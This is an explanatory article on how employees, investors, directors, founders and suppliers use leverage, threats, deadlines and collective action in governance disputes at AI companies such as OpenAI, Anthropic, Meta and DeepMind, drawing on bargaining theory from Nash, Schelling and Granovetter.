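# Leverage and coordination tactics in governance disputes at AI companies

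## Who can decide what at an AI company

A governance dispute at an AI company is a conflict over who runs the company, who owns it, or what its managers may do with the technology. Courts and shareholder votes settle some of these conflicts, and bargaining settles many of the others. Employees may threaten to resign together, investors may set deadlines on their funding, directors may dismiss an executive or resign, and executives may find another employer. When these tactics work, they work through leverage, the ability to get a concession because refusing it would harm the other side more than granting it.

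In the best-known case, the board of OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023. The directors had the legal right to do so and owed shareholders no duty to increase profits, according to TIME's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI's Mistakes*. No court or shareholder vote overruled them, but Altman had the job back five days later, after pressure from Microsoft (OpenAI's main investor), venture capitalists and employees who held valuable equity.

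Formal control is the legal right to make a decision, such as a board's right to dismiss the chief executive. Practical control is the ability to make a decision last, and it depends on staff, money and computing power. For a dismissal to last, the board needs cooperation from others, who can refuse even if they have no vote. Someone has to take the job, engineers have to keep working, investors have to keep funding the company, and a cloud provider has to keep supplying computing power.

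### What each party can decide, and what it can withhold

Directors hold most of the formal control. Under Delaware law, which governs OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and many other large American companies, the board appoints and dismisses the chief executive, approves the issue of new shares and decides whether to put a merger to shareholders. In an ordinary company, the shareholders elect the directors and expect them to look after the value of the shares. Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, is a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' interests. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which registered the company's shares for public sale, its directors must balance the financial interests of shareholders, the interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct, and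 the purpose of developing advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit.

That duty protects directors who turn down money more than it forces them to do so. Delaware lets only shareholders sue over how directors balance interests, and at a listed company they need 2% of the shares or $2 million worth, whichever is less. The lower threshold is about 24,000 shares at $83, the price of Anthropic's share offering in November 2026.

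Directors can withhold consent to a financing, a merger or a new ownership structure. They have little else to bargain with. They often own few shares, manage nobody, and learn about the company mostly from the executives they oversee.

That dependence gives executives considerable leverage. They hire, sign contracts, set research priorities and choose much of what the board hears. Fortune (2026) reported that former OpenAI directors testified in 2026 that Altman had misled them. Executives can also leave for a competitor or a new company and take colleagues with them. Anthropic's seven co-founders had all worked at OpenAI.

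Investors decide whatever their shares or contracts let them vote on, which at the leading AI companies is often very little. They have more power over the next funding round, but how much depends on the company's cash reserves. At the end of September 2026, Anthropic had $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments, against $69.8 billion in purchases and leases due within twelve months, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). An investor's threat to stay out of the next round would have carried little weight that autumn. But Anthropic's total commitments came to about $895.4 billion, so it will need either far more revenue or more outside funding, and investors may gain leverage.

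Employees usually have no say in who governs the company, but they can withhold the work it depends on. Anthropic had about 5,300 employees at the end of September 2026, and its revenue over the previous twelve months was more than $6.6 million per employee. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz cites both figures from the company's filing in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*. At that ratio, losing a few hundred researchers could cost the company far more than their salaries. One resignation seldom has that effect, so staff who want to change a decision have to act together.

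Suppliers of computing power can have leverage over an AI company without a seat on its board. Training a leading model takes data centres that only a handful of companies can provide, and several of those companies also invest in their customers. By early 2025 Amazon had committed $8 billion to Anthropic. It remained a minority investor without a board seat, according to NBC Los Angeles' *Amazon-backed AI firm Anthropic valued at $61.5 billion after latest round*, but its cloud division was Anthropic's "primary cloud and training partner". Amazon could not vote on who ran Anthropic, but it could have made the company very hard to run by withholding computing power, though this would have meant breaking a contract.

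Anthropic has since spread that risk. Its May 2026 funding announcement listed agreements with Amazon for up to five gigawatts of computing capacity, with Google and the chip designer Broadcom for another five, and with SpaceX for access to the chips in its Colossus data centres (Anthropic, 2026). The suppliers also depend on Anthropic. It has promised $111 billion to Google, $110 billion to Amazon and $31 billion to Microsoft "regardless of actual usage", according to a Wall Street Journal report that Mowshowitz quotes. Legal 500's *The Growth Equity Docket, No. 7* (2026) reports that Google and Broadcom also signed agreements to buy $30 billion and $42 billion of Anthropic's notes, a form of debt, while regulators were reviewing Anthropic's share offering. A supplier with that much money in a customer has good reason to keep providing it with computing capacity. The supplier's leverage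 is probably greatest when a contract comes up for renewal, or when the customer suddenly needs more capacity than it has ordered.

A US state's attorney general, its chief law officer, has influence over a company when a charity controls it. A nonprofit has no shareholders who could sue its directors for selling its property too cheaply, so the attorney general can sue instead. Two attorneys general had this power over OpenAI because its nonprofit was a Delaware corporation headquartered in California. They could not choose OpenAI's chief executive, but either could go to court over a transaction that shortchanged the charity. OpenAI therefore had to bargain for their consent when it changed its ownership structure in 2025. No charity controls Anthropic or Meta, and attorneys general have no comparable power over who owns them.

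### A nonprofit board and a founder with extra votes

Until October 2025, OpenAI was a nonprofit whose board controlled a for-profit company. The directors chose their own successors, and investors in the for-profit had a claim on profits but no vote on the board. On paper, few directors in American business had more freedom to act. But because investors, staff and Microsoft had no formal way to object to a decision, they could object only by withholding something, and in November 2023 they all put pressure on the board within the same few days.

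In the *Harvard Journal of Law & Technology*, the legal scholars Fan and Nguyen blame OpenAI's pairing of a nonprofit with a for-profit for friction on the board, what they call a management coup, and the later departure of safety researchers. They want corporate law to require every AI start-up's board to have a safety committee. Such a committee might have given OpenAI's directors better information, but it would not have given them engineers or money.

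OpenAI changed its ownership structure on 28 October 2025 in what it calls a recapitalisation, which turned its for-profit arm into a public benefit corporation. The nonprofit, renamed the OpenAI Foundation, kept the right to appoint the corporation's directors. According to Fortune, the Harvard law professor Jesse Fried argues that the restructuring does not solve the underlying problem.

Meta's founder, Mark Zuckerberg, relies on supervoting shares, which carry more than one vote each and let a founder keep control with a minority of the capital. A Class A share in Meta has one vote and a Class B share has ten, according to a company filing that Boardroom Alpha reproduces. On 1 October 2026, Zuckerberg owned 13.4% of Meta and controlled 60.6% of the votes, CNA's *Why is Meta creating a new class of non-voting shares* reported. Meta's board has the legal right to dismiss him, but he has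 the votes to replace the board, and the new directors could reappoint him. Staff could still cause problems for him by leaving, and suppliers could do so by cutting Meta off.

Zuckerberg can also use his votes as leverage by withholding them. In October 2026, Meta announced a plan to raise money for AI by issuing new non-voting shares. It had forecast capital spending of $135 billion to $145 billion for the year. A special committee of the board had proposed sunset provisions, which would have converted Zuckerberg's shares into ordinary ones if he died, became disabled, left the company or greatly reduced his stake. He indicated that he would not support a sunset or any large share sale that reduced his voting control, and the plan Meta announced preserved that control. Meta has since paused the new share issue while it defends a shareholder lawsuit, according to CNA's *Meta pauses Class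 C share issuance amid shareholder lawsuit*.

### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic splits formal control between its founders and a group of outsiders. The outsiders are the trustees of the Long-Term Benefit Trust, who have no financial stake in the company and can appoint directors. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* describes five trustees with backgrounds in AI safety, national security, public policy and social enterprise. When an early funding round closed, the company created a special class of stock, Class T, for the trust alone.

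*Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023) sets out a plan for the trust to elect one of Anthropic's five directors at first, then two, and then three, a majority. The business ethicist Ewan Kingston dates the majority to 14 April 2026, when Anthropic announced that the trust had appointed Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis. By the time Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November 2026, the trust could elect four of seven directors.

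Trustees appoint and advise but leave the running of the company to the board and its executives, according to an account of the final prospectus in Libnanews' *Anthropic*. They cannot dismiss the chief executive, Dario Amodei, themselves, according to NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* To remove him against his will, they would have to replace any of the directors they elect who objected, then rely on their four directors to outvote the other three.

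The founders' block of votes arrived late. The first confidential draft of the S-1 contained no founder share, and Anthropic added one in a later draft, according to Legal 500. Five classes of stock now divide the votes and the profits:

| Class | Main holders | Votes | Claim on profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors | One per share on general matters | Yes |
| N | Business partners such as Google and Amazon | None, except where the law requires | Yes |
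| F | A company that seven co-founders own (one share) | 50.1% of the total on general matters, including the election of directors outside the trust's quota | No |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects and removes a majority of the directors | No |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Certain limited matters | No |

In its filing, Anthropic defended the founders' 50.1% share by calling the seven "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission", according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*. Each founder, including Amodei, has one vote on how to use the share, so any four of them can direct it, as Protos' *Anthropic IPO Live* noted. If they cannot form a majority, the share generally follows the split among Class A holders.

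The founders' share has no fixed expiry date. If fewer than three eligible founders remain for 90 days in a row, the company takes the share back without payment after a further 450 days. The trust would then keep its appointments, and Class A holders would fill the other seats. Directors would also move to staggered three-year terms, an old defence against hostile takeovers, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*.

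Shareholders have always had a way to overrule the trustees. In the original design, a supermajority of stockholders could change the trust and its powers without the trustees' consent. The trust's outside lawyers presented this as a failsafe. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, a sceptical forum post, suggested that it might undermine the whole arrangement, since so much depended on how large the supermajority had to be and who held the stock.

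*Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation*, a post about the company's charter as it stood before the share offering, was more reassuring. Changing the trust by amending the charter required a stockholder vote at a defined level, the "Transfer Approval Threshold", and the agreement of at least 75% of the board, or four directors on a board of five. Once the trust had chosen three of the five, no such amendment could pass without at least two of its appointees. The protection did not necessarily extend to the trust agreement, a separate document, and the post left open whether stockholders could change the trust more easily through that agreement.

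Fried and Reiter (2026), in *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk*, call the stockholders' override a "kill switch" and think investors had good reason to want one. Their cautionary example is the ice cream maker Ben & Jerry's, where guardians of the company's social mission had powers that investors could not override. They judge that those guardians harmed investors and achieved the opposite of the mission. Fortune counts only three for-profit companies that have ever had such guardians, including OpenAI and Anthropic, so their argument rests on very few cases. Still, it explains why investors might accept a trust only if they could get rid of it.

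The 2026 filing appears to give an override to different people. Mowshowitz reads it as letting the founders overrule the trust if the employees side with them. The employees would presumably vote through their Class E stock, which he says they receive almost entirely in proportion to the shares they have pledged to charity. If he is right, the outcome of a fight between trustees and management at Anthropic would depend on the staff, as it partly did at OpenAI in 2023, except that Anthropic's staff could vote as well as leave. Anthropic also planned for the possible end of the Class T stock itself, to "preserve long-term flexibility if circumstances change".

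No open conflict has tested any of this. Up to early December 2026 there was no public sign that the trustees had removed a director against management's wishes, or that anyone had tried to override the trustees. The trustees may have had no cause to act, and a trust that chooses directors carefully might never need a public fight. TIME reported that during the OpenAI crisis Anthropic's general counsel, Brian Israel, told anxious investors and customers that the same thing could not happen at his company. The legal structure is different, but if four directors dismissed Amodei with the trustees' backing, they would still need researchers, money and data centres, and his six fellow founders would hold most of the votes on everything outside the trust's quota.

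### What an employee gives up by leaving

Employees' leverage over a board depends partly on what they would lose by resigning. Many employees of AI companies receive part of their pay in shares, or in units that behave like shares, spread over several years. Vested equity is the portion an employee has already earned. Suppose a company grants an engineer 10,000 shares over four years, and each share is worth $100. After two years, 5,000 shares worth $500,000 have vested. If she resigns then, she forfeits the other 5,000.

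Even the vested half is hard to turn into cash while the company is private, because its shares have no open market. A tender offer is an organised sale in which staff or early investors of a private company can sell shares for cash. Anthropic bought back shares from its staff this way in 2025. People with at least two years' service could sell up to 20% of their shares, with a limit of $2 million per person, according to The Decoder's *Some Anthropic staffers are poised to become millionaires this month*. If the engineer's company applied the same 20% limit to her vested shares, she could sell 1,000 of them for $100,000 and keep 4,000, worth $400,000 on paper.

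If she resigns the next day, she loses the $500,000 in unvested shares. What happens to the $400,000 depends on her employer. Anthropic let former employees take part in its 2025 sale. A company that excludes former employees from such sales may leave them unable to sell their shares for years, and staff who know this will think hard before leaving or criticising the company.

A rival employer can offset what she would lose by leaving if it offers her $500,000 of its own stock. A crisis can also change the calculation. If a boardroom fight drives the share price from $100 to $40, her 9,000 remaining shares, vested and unvested, fall from $900,000 to $360,000, so she loses $540,000 even if she stays. Employees therefore have a financial stake in who wins. Altman's dismissal in 2023 seemed likely to sink OpenAI's valuation of more than $80 billion, though people still disagree about how much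 that influenced the staff who backed him.

After a company lists on the stock market and its initial restrictions on sales end, it no longer controls when shareholders can sell. When Anthropic listed, most existing holders had agreed not to sell for up to 180 days, and the co-founders and largest holders for up to 365, with some earlier releases. Employees other than the founders could sell up to 10% of their holdings on the first day, The Tech Portal reported. Once those restrictions end, people who resign from Anthropic can sell their vested shares on the open market, and the company can no longer use access to a tender offer as leverage. They still forfeit any unvested equity when they resign.

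## How threats, deadlines and mass action work

An engineer who can sell her vested shares and start a comparable job next week loses little by resigning. She can also use that freedom without resigning, by telling her managers what would make her leave. In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman called leaving an organisation "exit" and trying to change it from inside "voice". He argued that the possibility of exit gives complaints much of their force. But easy exit can also weaken voice, because the people who care most tend to leave first. A threat of mass resignation uses the possibility of exit to strengthen voice, and it has to be made before people leave, because those who have left have nothing more to withhold.

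### How fallbacks shape a bargain

How much each side can demand depends on its fallback, which is what it has if they reach no agreement. The mathematician John Nash formalized this in *The Bargaining Problem* (1950), which includes talks between an employer and a union among its examples. He set the value of no agreement at zero for each side, so every other value is a gain or loss relative to the fallback. He then set three conditions for a reasonable solution. Two rational people would not settle for a bargain if another would leave both better off. If they would pick a certain bargain from a wide range, they should still pick it when some of the rejected options are removed. If their positions are symmetrical, they should gain equally. The only rule that meets these conditions is to choose the agreement that maximizes the product of the two gains. Where money measures the gains on both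 sides, each side gets its fallback plus half of the total gain from the agreement.

Suppose an AI lab is worth 100 if its board and its staff agree. Without an agreement, the board would have assets worth 30 and the staff other jobs worth 20. Agreement adds 50, which they split equally, so the board gets 30 + 25 = 55 and the staff get 20 + 25 = 45. The product of their gains is 25 × 25 = 625, whereas a split of 60 and 40 would give 30 × 20 = 600.

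If a rival now offers the staff jobs worth 50, agreement adds only 20, and the split becomes 40 for the board and 60 for the staff. The staff gain 15 without taking up the offer, and the lab's value does not change. If a mass walkout would also cut the board's fallback to 5, perhaps because customers would leave once nobody could maintain the models, the board gets 27.5 and the staff get 72.5.

| Situation | Board's fallback | Staff's fallback | Added by agreement | Board gets | Staff get |
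|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No outside offer | 30 | 20 | 50 | 55 | 45 |
| Rival offers jobs | 30 | 50 | 20 | 40 | 60 |
| Rival offers jobs, and a walkout would damage the lab | 5 | 50 | 45 | 27.5 | 72.5 |

In general, the board gets (100 + its own fallback − the staff's fallback) ÷ 2. The staff gain as much from taking a point off the board's fallback as from adding a point to their own. No deal can satisfy both sides once the two fallbacks add up to more than the lab is worth. If the rival's jobs were worth 75, for example, the fallbacks would total 105, and the staff would do better to leave than to accept any deal the board would offer.

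Parties to governance disputes seldom bargain over money alone. They also trade board seats, investigations and jobs, which they may value very differently. Nash also analyzed bargaining without money, using the example of two people, Bill and Jack, who swap belongings. In the solution, Bill gives Jack a book, a whip, a ball and a bat in exchange for a pen, a toy and a knife. Bill gains 12 on his own scale and Jack gains 5 on his. The solution doesn't require comparing the two scales, because doubling all of Jack's numbers would leave the best swap unchanged. Similarly, a director who cares more about an independent inquiry than about her board seat can give up the seat in exchange for the inquiry.

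Nash assumed that each side knows exactly what the other wants, but a board may not even know its own fallback. Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole, in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (1997), linked effective authority to information. A superior with the right to overrule a subordinate will often approve the subordinate's proposal if she knows too little to find a better one. This is one reason a board can have formal control without practical control. If it relies on its chief executive for information, it may have little idea how many people would leave with that executive.

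### When a threat is credible

The threat of a walkout in the example gets the staff 72.5 only if the board believes they would carry it out. Suppose the board answers that 60 is its final offer. Staff who walk out get 50, so they would lose 10 by carrying out the threat, and the board can work that out too. Nash's 1950 paper left such cases aside and dealt with the simpler case in which neither party could affect the other's welfare without consent. He added threats to the theory in *Two-Person Cooperative Games* (1953).

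The economist Thomas Schelling explained in *An Essay on Bargaining* (1956) how people make such threats believable, writing that "the power to constrain an adversary may depend on the power to bind oneself". His example is a buyer who values a house at $20,000 but wants it for $16,000. The buyer makes an enforceable bet with a third person that he will forfeit $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000. At $16,001 the house would then cost him $21,001, so he would refuse. If the seller knows about the bet and has not made a similar commitment, the seller does best to accept $16,000.

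Few people can arrange a bet like that, and Schelling was more interested in the substitutes. Union leaders sometimes stir up their members before wage talks, until accepting a low offer would lose them their positions. A negotiator can point to instructions from a board that will not meet again for months. Most often people stake their reputation, which requires publicity because backing down only damages a reputation if others see it. A signed open letter works this way, since a signatory who stays on after the company refuses has to explain herself to everyone else who signed. Schelling noted that the seller could undo the house buyer's bet by paying the third person to cancel it, and that bets with many people would be harder to cancel. A company would likewise find it harder to buy off several hundred colleagues than one.

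Wording matters because any visible loophole weakens a threat. "We will resign on Friday unless the board reinstates her" leaves less room for interpretation than "We may take further steps if our concerns are not addressed," which lets both sides agree later that the time for further steps has not come. Schelling also recommended breaking a large threat into small ones. A funder who threatens to end all support may seem to be bluffing, since both sides would suffer, but one who trims the payment after each breach soon builds a record of following through. Staff can do something similar by refusing one project before they threaten to refuse all work, though resignation is hard to divide in this way.

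A commitment leaves the other side with what lawyers call the "last clear chance" to avoid the damage. The tactic works only if the other side can still act. When both parties commit to incompatible demands, perhaps because their messages crossed, they are stuck with an outcome that neither wanted. Both would then like to undo the commitments, though they disagree about how, and each needs an excuse that protects its reputation. Schelling advised giving the opponent such an excuse by showing that a concession is consistent with what the opponent said before. In a boardroom dispute, an inquiry or an interim appointment could provide the excuse.

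The threatened party has defences too, and the best is to act before anyone makes the threat, because a threat cannot deter what has already happened. A board that has signed a binding contract with a new chief executive is harder to sway than one that is still looking. But if the staff commit to carrying out their threat anyway, both sides lose.

Some threats work only when paired with a promise. In one of Schelling's games, a player must threaten harm if the opponent refuses and promise restraint if the opponent gives way, because without the promise the opponent would do no better by conceding. Similarly, staff who threaten to resign must convince the board that they will stay if it concedes, since it has no reason to concede if they will leave anyway.

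### Why some letters spread and others stop

Each employee decides for herself whether to sign, and signing alone is risky. The sociologist Mark Granovetter modelled such decisions in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978). A person's threshold is the number or proportion of others who must act before she does, the point at which the benefits of joining begin to outweigh the drawbacks. He listed strikes among the applications and expected teachers without tenure to have higher thresholds than teachers with it. By the same reasoning, an engineer with a lot of unvested equity should have a higher threshold than one who could retire.

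An employee's signing threshold is the number of colleagues who must sign a letter before that employee will. If a hundred employees have thresholds of 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 99, the person with threshold 0 signs unprompted, the person with threshold 1 signs next, and the rest follow in turn until the letter has a hundred names. If the person with threshold 1 had a threshold of 2 instead, nobody would be willing to sign second, and the letter would end with one name. An outsider would probably call the first workforce united and the second content, even though they differ only in one person's threshold.

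Granovetter expressed the process as r(t + 1) = F(r(t)), where r(t) is the proportion who have joined at step t and F(x) is the proportion whose threshold is x or lower. Joining stops when F(r) = r, meaning that everyone whose threshold has been met has already joined. He also applied the formula to groups of 100 people whose thresholds follow a bell-shaped distribution with an average of 25. If the standard deviation, a measure of how much the thresholds vary, is 12, the formula predicts that about four people will sign a letter. If it is 13, the formula predicts that nearly everyone will sign, even though the average threshold is the same.

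Organisers can close the gap by lowering thresholds. If everyone's threshold falls by one, with the lone instigator staying at 0, the sequence becomes 0, 1, 1, 2, 3 and so on up to 98, and all hundred sign again. A rival's job offer could have that effect because it makes signing safer for everyone at once, and so could a promise of legal help or a respected manager's signature. The job offer can therefore both improve the staff's fallback and make it easier for them to act together.

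The final number of signatures is not a reliable measure of opinion, however long the list. Granovetter warned that inferring individual dispositions from collective outcomes is hazardous. A person with a threshold of 99 signs because 99 colleagues already have, perhaps from conviction, perhaps from fear of standing out. Signing is also a smaller sacrifice than resigning, so the same person may have a threshold of 20 for signing and 90 for resigning. Granovetter's model does not explain where these thresholds come from.

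### Common knowledge and conditional pledges

Employees can respond to one another's decisions only if they know about them, and private knowledge may not be enough. Suppose two researchers would each sign if the other did, and an organiser tells each in confidence that the other is willing. Neither researcher knows whether the other has been told about her, so each may still expect the other to hold back. They lack common knowledge, an idea the political scientist Michael Chwe used in *Rational Ritual* (2001). A fact is common knowledge when everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end. Public ceremonies create common knowledge because the people attending can see one another watching.

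A running count of signatures on a shared page lets employees check whether enough colleagues have signed for them to join, and they know their colleagues see the same number. The board can also use the count to revise its estimate of the consequences of refusing. Publishing names makes the count harder to fake, but it exposes early signatories to retaliation at the stage when the letter is most likely to fail.

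A conditional pledge, which is a promise to act that binds only if enough others make the same promise, deals with that risk. In the group where the letter stopped at one name, two people have a threshold of 2. If they agree to sign together, each meets her threshold because she can count the instigator and her partner. That makes three signatures, so the person with threshold 3 joins, and the signing continues until the letter has a hundred names. In Chwe's models, too, the fragility in Granovetter's example depends heavily on people not being able to communicate in both directions.

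An organiser can do this for the whole workforce by collecting names in confidence and publishing them only when they reach an agreed number. If employees instead sign one at a time, starting from nobody, signing stops as soon as too few have signed to persuade anyone else. A pledge can go straight to the largest group in which everyone is willing to sign if the others do, which in this example is the whole workforce. The pledge never takes effect if the number is too high, and signatories have to trust whoever holds the list and trust one another to follow through. Schelling imagined two people who each agree to give a million dollars to the Red Cross if the other does too. Whoever goes second is tempted to keep the money. They can reduce the risk by alternating small payments, so that neither ever stands to lose more than one payment. Employees who want to resign together cannot do so in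 instalments, but they can take visible steps towards it, such as signing and then accepting an outside offer.

### What deadlines do

An ultimatum usually attaches a date to a threat. The date can favour either side, depending on whose fallback changes when it passes. In the earlier example, the staff got 60 because they held job offers worth 50. If those offers expire on Monday and the staff's fallback drops back to 20, a board that can stall until Tuesday gets 55 instead of 40. If instead the board would run out of money on Monday, the staff would gain by waiting. If nothing else happens on the date, the deadline changes neither fallback, and whoever set it can extend it, though this makes their next deadline somewhat less credible.

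Negotiators often settle just before time runs out. In one sample of court cases that Williams published in 1983, 70% settled in the last thirty days before trial and 13% on the day itself. Alvin Roth, Keith Murnighan and Françoise Schoumaker studied this deadline effect in laboratory experiments in 1988. Pairs of anonymous participants had a few minutes to divide lottery tickets by exchanging messages through computers, and they got nothing if they failed to agree in time. A large share of the agreements came in the final seconds. The terms shifted when the experimenters varied the prizes and participants' information, but the rush at the end changed much less.

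Theorists disagree about why people wait when they could have had the same deal earlier. In *Bargaining with Deadlines and Imperfect Player Control* (1993), Ching-to Albert Ma and Michael Manove studied bargainers whose offers take a random time to arrive. They delay at first, then make and reject offers, and reach any agreement near the deadline. Sometimes they miss the deadline, even though a deal would have helped both. On average they split the gain almost evenly, so in this model waiting gives neither side much advantage.

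Other explanations depend on what the parties believe. *Optimism, Deadline Effect, and Stochastic Deadlines* attributes the delay to parties who overrate their own bargaining power. In that model, the effect disappears if the deadline comes at a random time and the parties can make offers very frequently. In Jack Fanning's *Reputational Bargaining and Deadlines* (2016), deals still come late even when nobody knows exactly when the deadline will arrive. His bargainers copy the demands of stubborn people who never give in, and each holds out in the hope that the other will yield first. The two theories therefore seem to have different implications for an investor choosing between "by Friday" and "soon". A vague date might remove the reason to wait, or it might lead to a standoff in which the money is gone before anybody gives way.

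In *'Take it or Leave it' Offers* (2015), Selcuk Ozyurt modelled negotiators who can pretend to be bound to carry out their threats, and found that bargaining power shifts towards whoever can influence the deadline.

### The ultimatum game, and what laboratories leave out

In the ultimatum game, one person proposes how to divide a sum of money and another accepts or rejects the offer. If the responder rejects it, both get nothing. If both care only about money, the responder should take any positive amount, so the proposer should keep nearly everything. Werner Güth, Rolf Schmittberger and Bernd Schwarze ran the game in 1982 with sums of 4 or 10 German marks. In the 21 cases that Falk summarises in *Experimental and behavioral economics*, proposers offered 37% on average, and seven offered an equal split. When the participants played again a week later, the average offer fell to 32%, two proposers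 offered half, and responders rejected five of the 21 offers.

So people with some experience asked for more, and about a quarter of the responders gave up money to refuse them. In the lab example with fallbacks of 30 and 50, a board that cared only about money would accept a final demand from staff that left it with 31, because its fallback is 30. The experiment suggests that real directors might well refuse. Economists disputed how far this result damages the standard theory, and Falk presents it alongside a 1985 reply by Binmore, Shaked and Sutton defending the theory. Responders did reject offers, though, so anyone planning an ultimatum should allow for an opponent who would accept a loss to avoid being humiliated.

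These games differ greatly from a dispute over an AI company. The participants divided small sums, knew the rules, and had no careers or colleagues to think about afterwards. They could not bring in a third party halfway through, whereas a board can look for a merger and staff can look for a new employer. Directors also have legal duties, and a director of a charity may not be free to give up its purpose in return for a better offer. Each player in the laboratory was one person with one set of aims. *What Slips the Mind Stalls the Deal* (2025) points out that a "player" may be an organisation whose members share goals but communicate badly, and suggests that the resulting forgetfulness is another cause of late deals. Members of a divided board may also disagree about goals.

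A good theory can make real events look more deliberate than they were. *Reason Divorced from Reality* (2006) accuses Schelling of misrepresenting the bargaining over Cuba and Vietnam that he used as examples. Schelling himself conceded in 1956 that an observer can seldom tell whether somebody used a tactic by calculation, intuition or accident. For example, an open letter may change a board's fallback even if the people who wrote it were simply angry.

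### Conditions for success

The theory gives several predictions that the record of actual disputes can bear out or contradict:

1. Pressure works when it changes what one side would have without a deal. Staff with job offers they could really accept should get more than staff with only a petition.
2. A threat fails if the people making it would plainly be better off not carrying it out, unless they have bound themselves in a way the other side can see.
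3. The other side concedes only if it can still meet the demand and believes that conceding will stop the harm.
4. Mass action tends to stay very small or grow very large. Growth depends on the first few signatories and on whether colleagues can see the count or pledge together.
5. A deadline brings concessions when something outside the control of the party that set it will happen on that date. Empty deadlines slip.
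6. A board can hold out if it has a replacement for whatever the other side withholds, or if it cares more about the decision than about the loss.
7. When both sides have committed themselves in public, they settle only if each can find a way to retreat without appearing to.

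## Early bargaining by founders, funders and staff, 2014 to 2021

The founders of DeepMind, a London AI laboratory, had the most leverage just before they sold it to Google in January 2014 for a reported £400 million. Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman also asked Google to keep their technology out of military and surveillance work and to set up an ethics board to oversee its use. Google agreed. Efrati reported in *Google Beat Facebook for DeepMind, Creates Ethics Board* (2014) that Google had competition for the purchase.

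Because a second buyer was interested, the founders could turn down a bad offer with little risk, while Google might lose the laboratory to a competitor. Google also gave up little by agreeing to the conditions. It never published the names of the ethics board's members, and after the sale the founders had no shareholder vote they could use to hold it to its promises.

DeepMind's leaders spent years negotiating with Google to win back some independence. In May 2021 the Wall Street Journal, citing unnamed people familiar with the talks, reported that Google had ended them. According to a summary in Fudzilla's *Google calls off Deepmind talks* (2021), DeepMind's senior managers had asked for an independent legal structure like those that nonprofit groups use, because they feared that a single company would otherwise control very powerful AI.

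By then the consequences of failed talks had changed. Google would still own DeepMind, its research and its computers, and the founders could resign but would have to start again without them. DeepMind also depended on its owner for money. It lost £477 million in 2019, and Google's parent company, Alphabet, wrote off £1.1 billion of DeepMind's debts that year. Fudzilla noted that Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, regarded AI as the key to the company's future, so Google would have given up far more by granting DeepMind autonomy in 2021 than it had by agreeing to an ethics board in 2014.

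The founders' main remaining leverage was the chance that they and their researchers would leave. Google could reduce that risk with pay, computing power and freedom to publish, all smaller concessions than giving up control. Hassabis failed to take DeepMind out of Google's control, but he stayed. In 2023 Google merged DeepMind with Google Brain, its other main AI laboratory, and put him in charge of the combined group, so he ran more of Google's AI research.

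### Musk's demand for control of OpenAI

OpenAI was founded in December 2015 partly out of fear of Hassabis and Google. Its founders wanted to prevent any one person from controlling artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that could match people at most intellectual work. According to Piedmont Exedra, co-founder Greg Brockman, now OpenAI's president, testified in 2026 that Elon Musk, its largest early donor, had said Hassabis should not become the "Dictator of AGI". In 2017 Brockman and the chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, raised the same objection about Musk himself.

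Much of the written evidence comes from OpenAI, which published a selection of emails and texts while Musk was suing it (OpenAI, 2024). The trial of *Musk v. Altman* in 2026 added testimony and more documents. In the emails, all the founders agreed that OpenAI needed far more computing power. Sutskever wrote in July 2017 that it should go from 600 specialised chips to 5,000 as soon as possible, and that there was reason to believe AGI could be built with less than $10 billion of hardware. Donors were unlikely to give billions. Brockman told a colleague that month that Musk thought a nonprofit had been the right structure early on but might no longer be. In August, after OpenAI's software beat top players at the video game *Dota 2*, Musk wrote that it was time for the next step.

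The founders then negotiated over a for-profit company. Musk wanted to be its chief executive and own more than half of it. Shivon Zilis, his go-between with OpenAI, reported that he seemed "fairly non-negotiable" on a stake of 50% to 60%. He proposed a board in an email to Sutskever on 13 September. Investors in the first round, mostly Musk, could appoint four directors, and common stockholders would elect three, in practice Brockman, Sutskever and Sam Altman. Musk wrote that he would "unequivocally have initial control of the company" but that this would change quickly. He expected the board to grow to 12 or 16 members. On a board of 16, his four seats would give him a quarter of the votes, which he called his minimum comfort level.

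Musk could have kept his control from shrinking under a rule in the same email, which required all but one of the existing directors to agree before another could be added. On a full board of seven, that meant six votes, so any two of Musk's four appointees could have stopped the board from growing and preserved his majority. He might have had good reasons to let it grow, since new investors would probably want seats. *Elon Musk tells his side of OpenAI's beginnings in trial* (Ortutay, 2026) reported his testimony that his stake in Tesla, his car company, had fallen from a majority to about 15% in the same way. Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk* (2026) reported Altman's testimony that Musk would not sign a contract limiting his control to the early period.

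Musk had already threatened to withhold money. In testimony reported in WIRED's *‘I Actually Thought He Was Going to Hit Me’*, Brockman described a meeting at Musk's mansion in August 2017, shortly after Musk had given him and Sutskever new Teslas. When the two proposed shared control, Musk refused, stormed around the table and said he would stop funding the nonprofit until they quit. Zilis called that night to tell them the talks were not over. Musk may have meant the threat, but the call gave them reason to think he would still bargain.

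### The co-founders' objections and Musk's reply

On 20 September Sutskever sent Musk and Altman an email he and Brockman had written. They had been close to a final commitment the day before, but now thought they had made a mistake. They offered to give up equity and personal control and to make themselves easy to dismiss, but they would not accept a structure in which Musk could end up with "unilateral absolute control over the AGI". They wrote that Musk had told them he did not want such control, but that the way he had negotiated suggested otherwise. For instance, he had insisted on being chief executive so that everyone would know who was in charge, although he said he hated the job.

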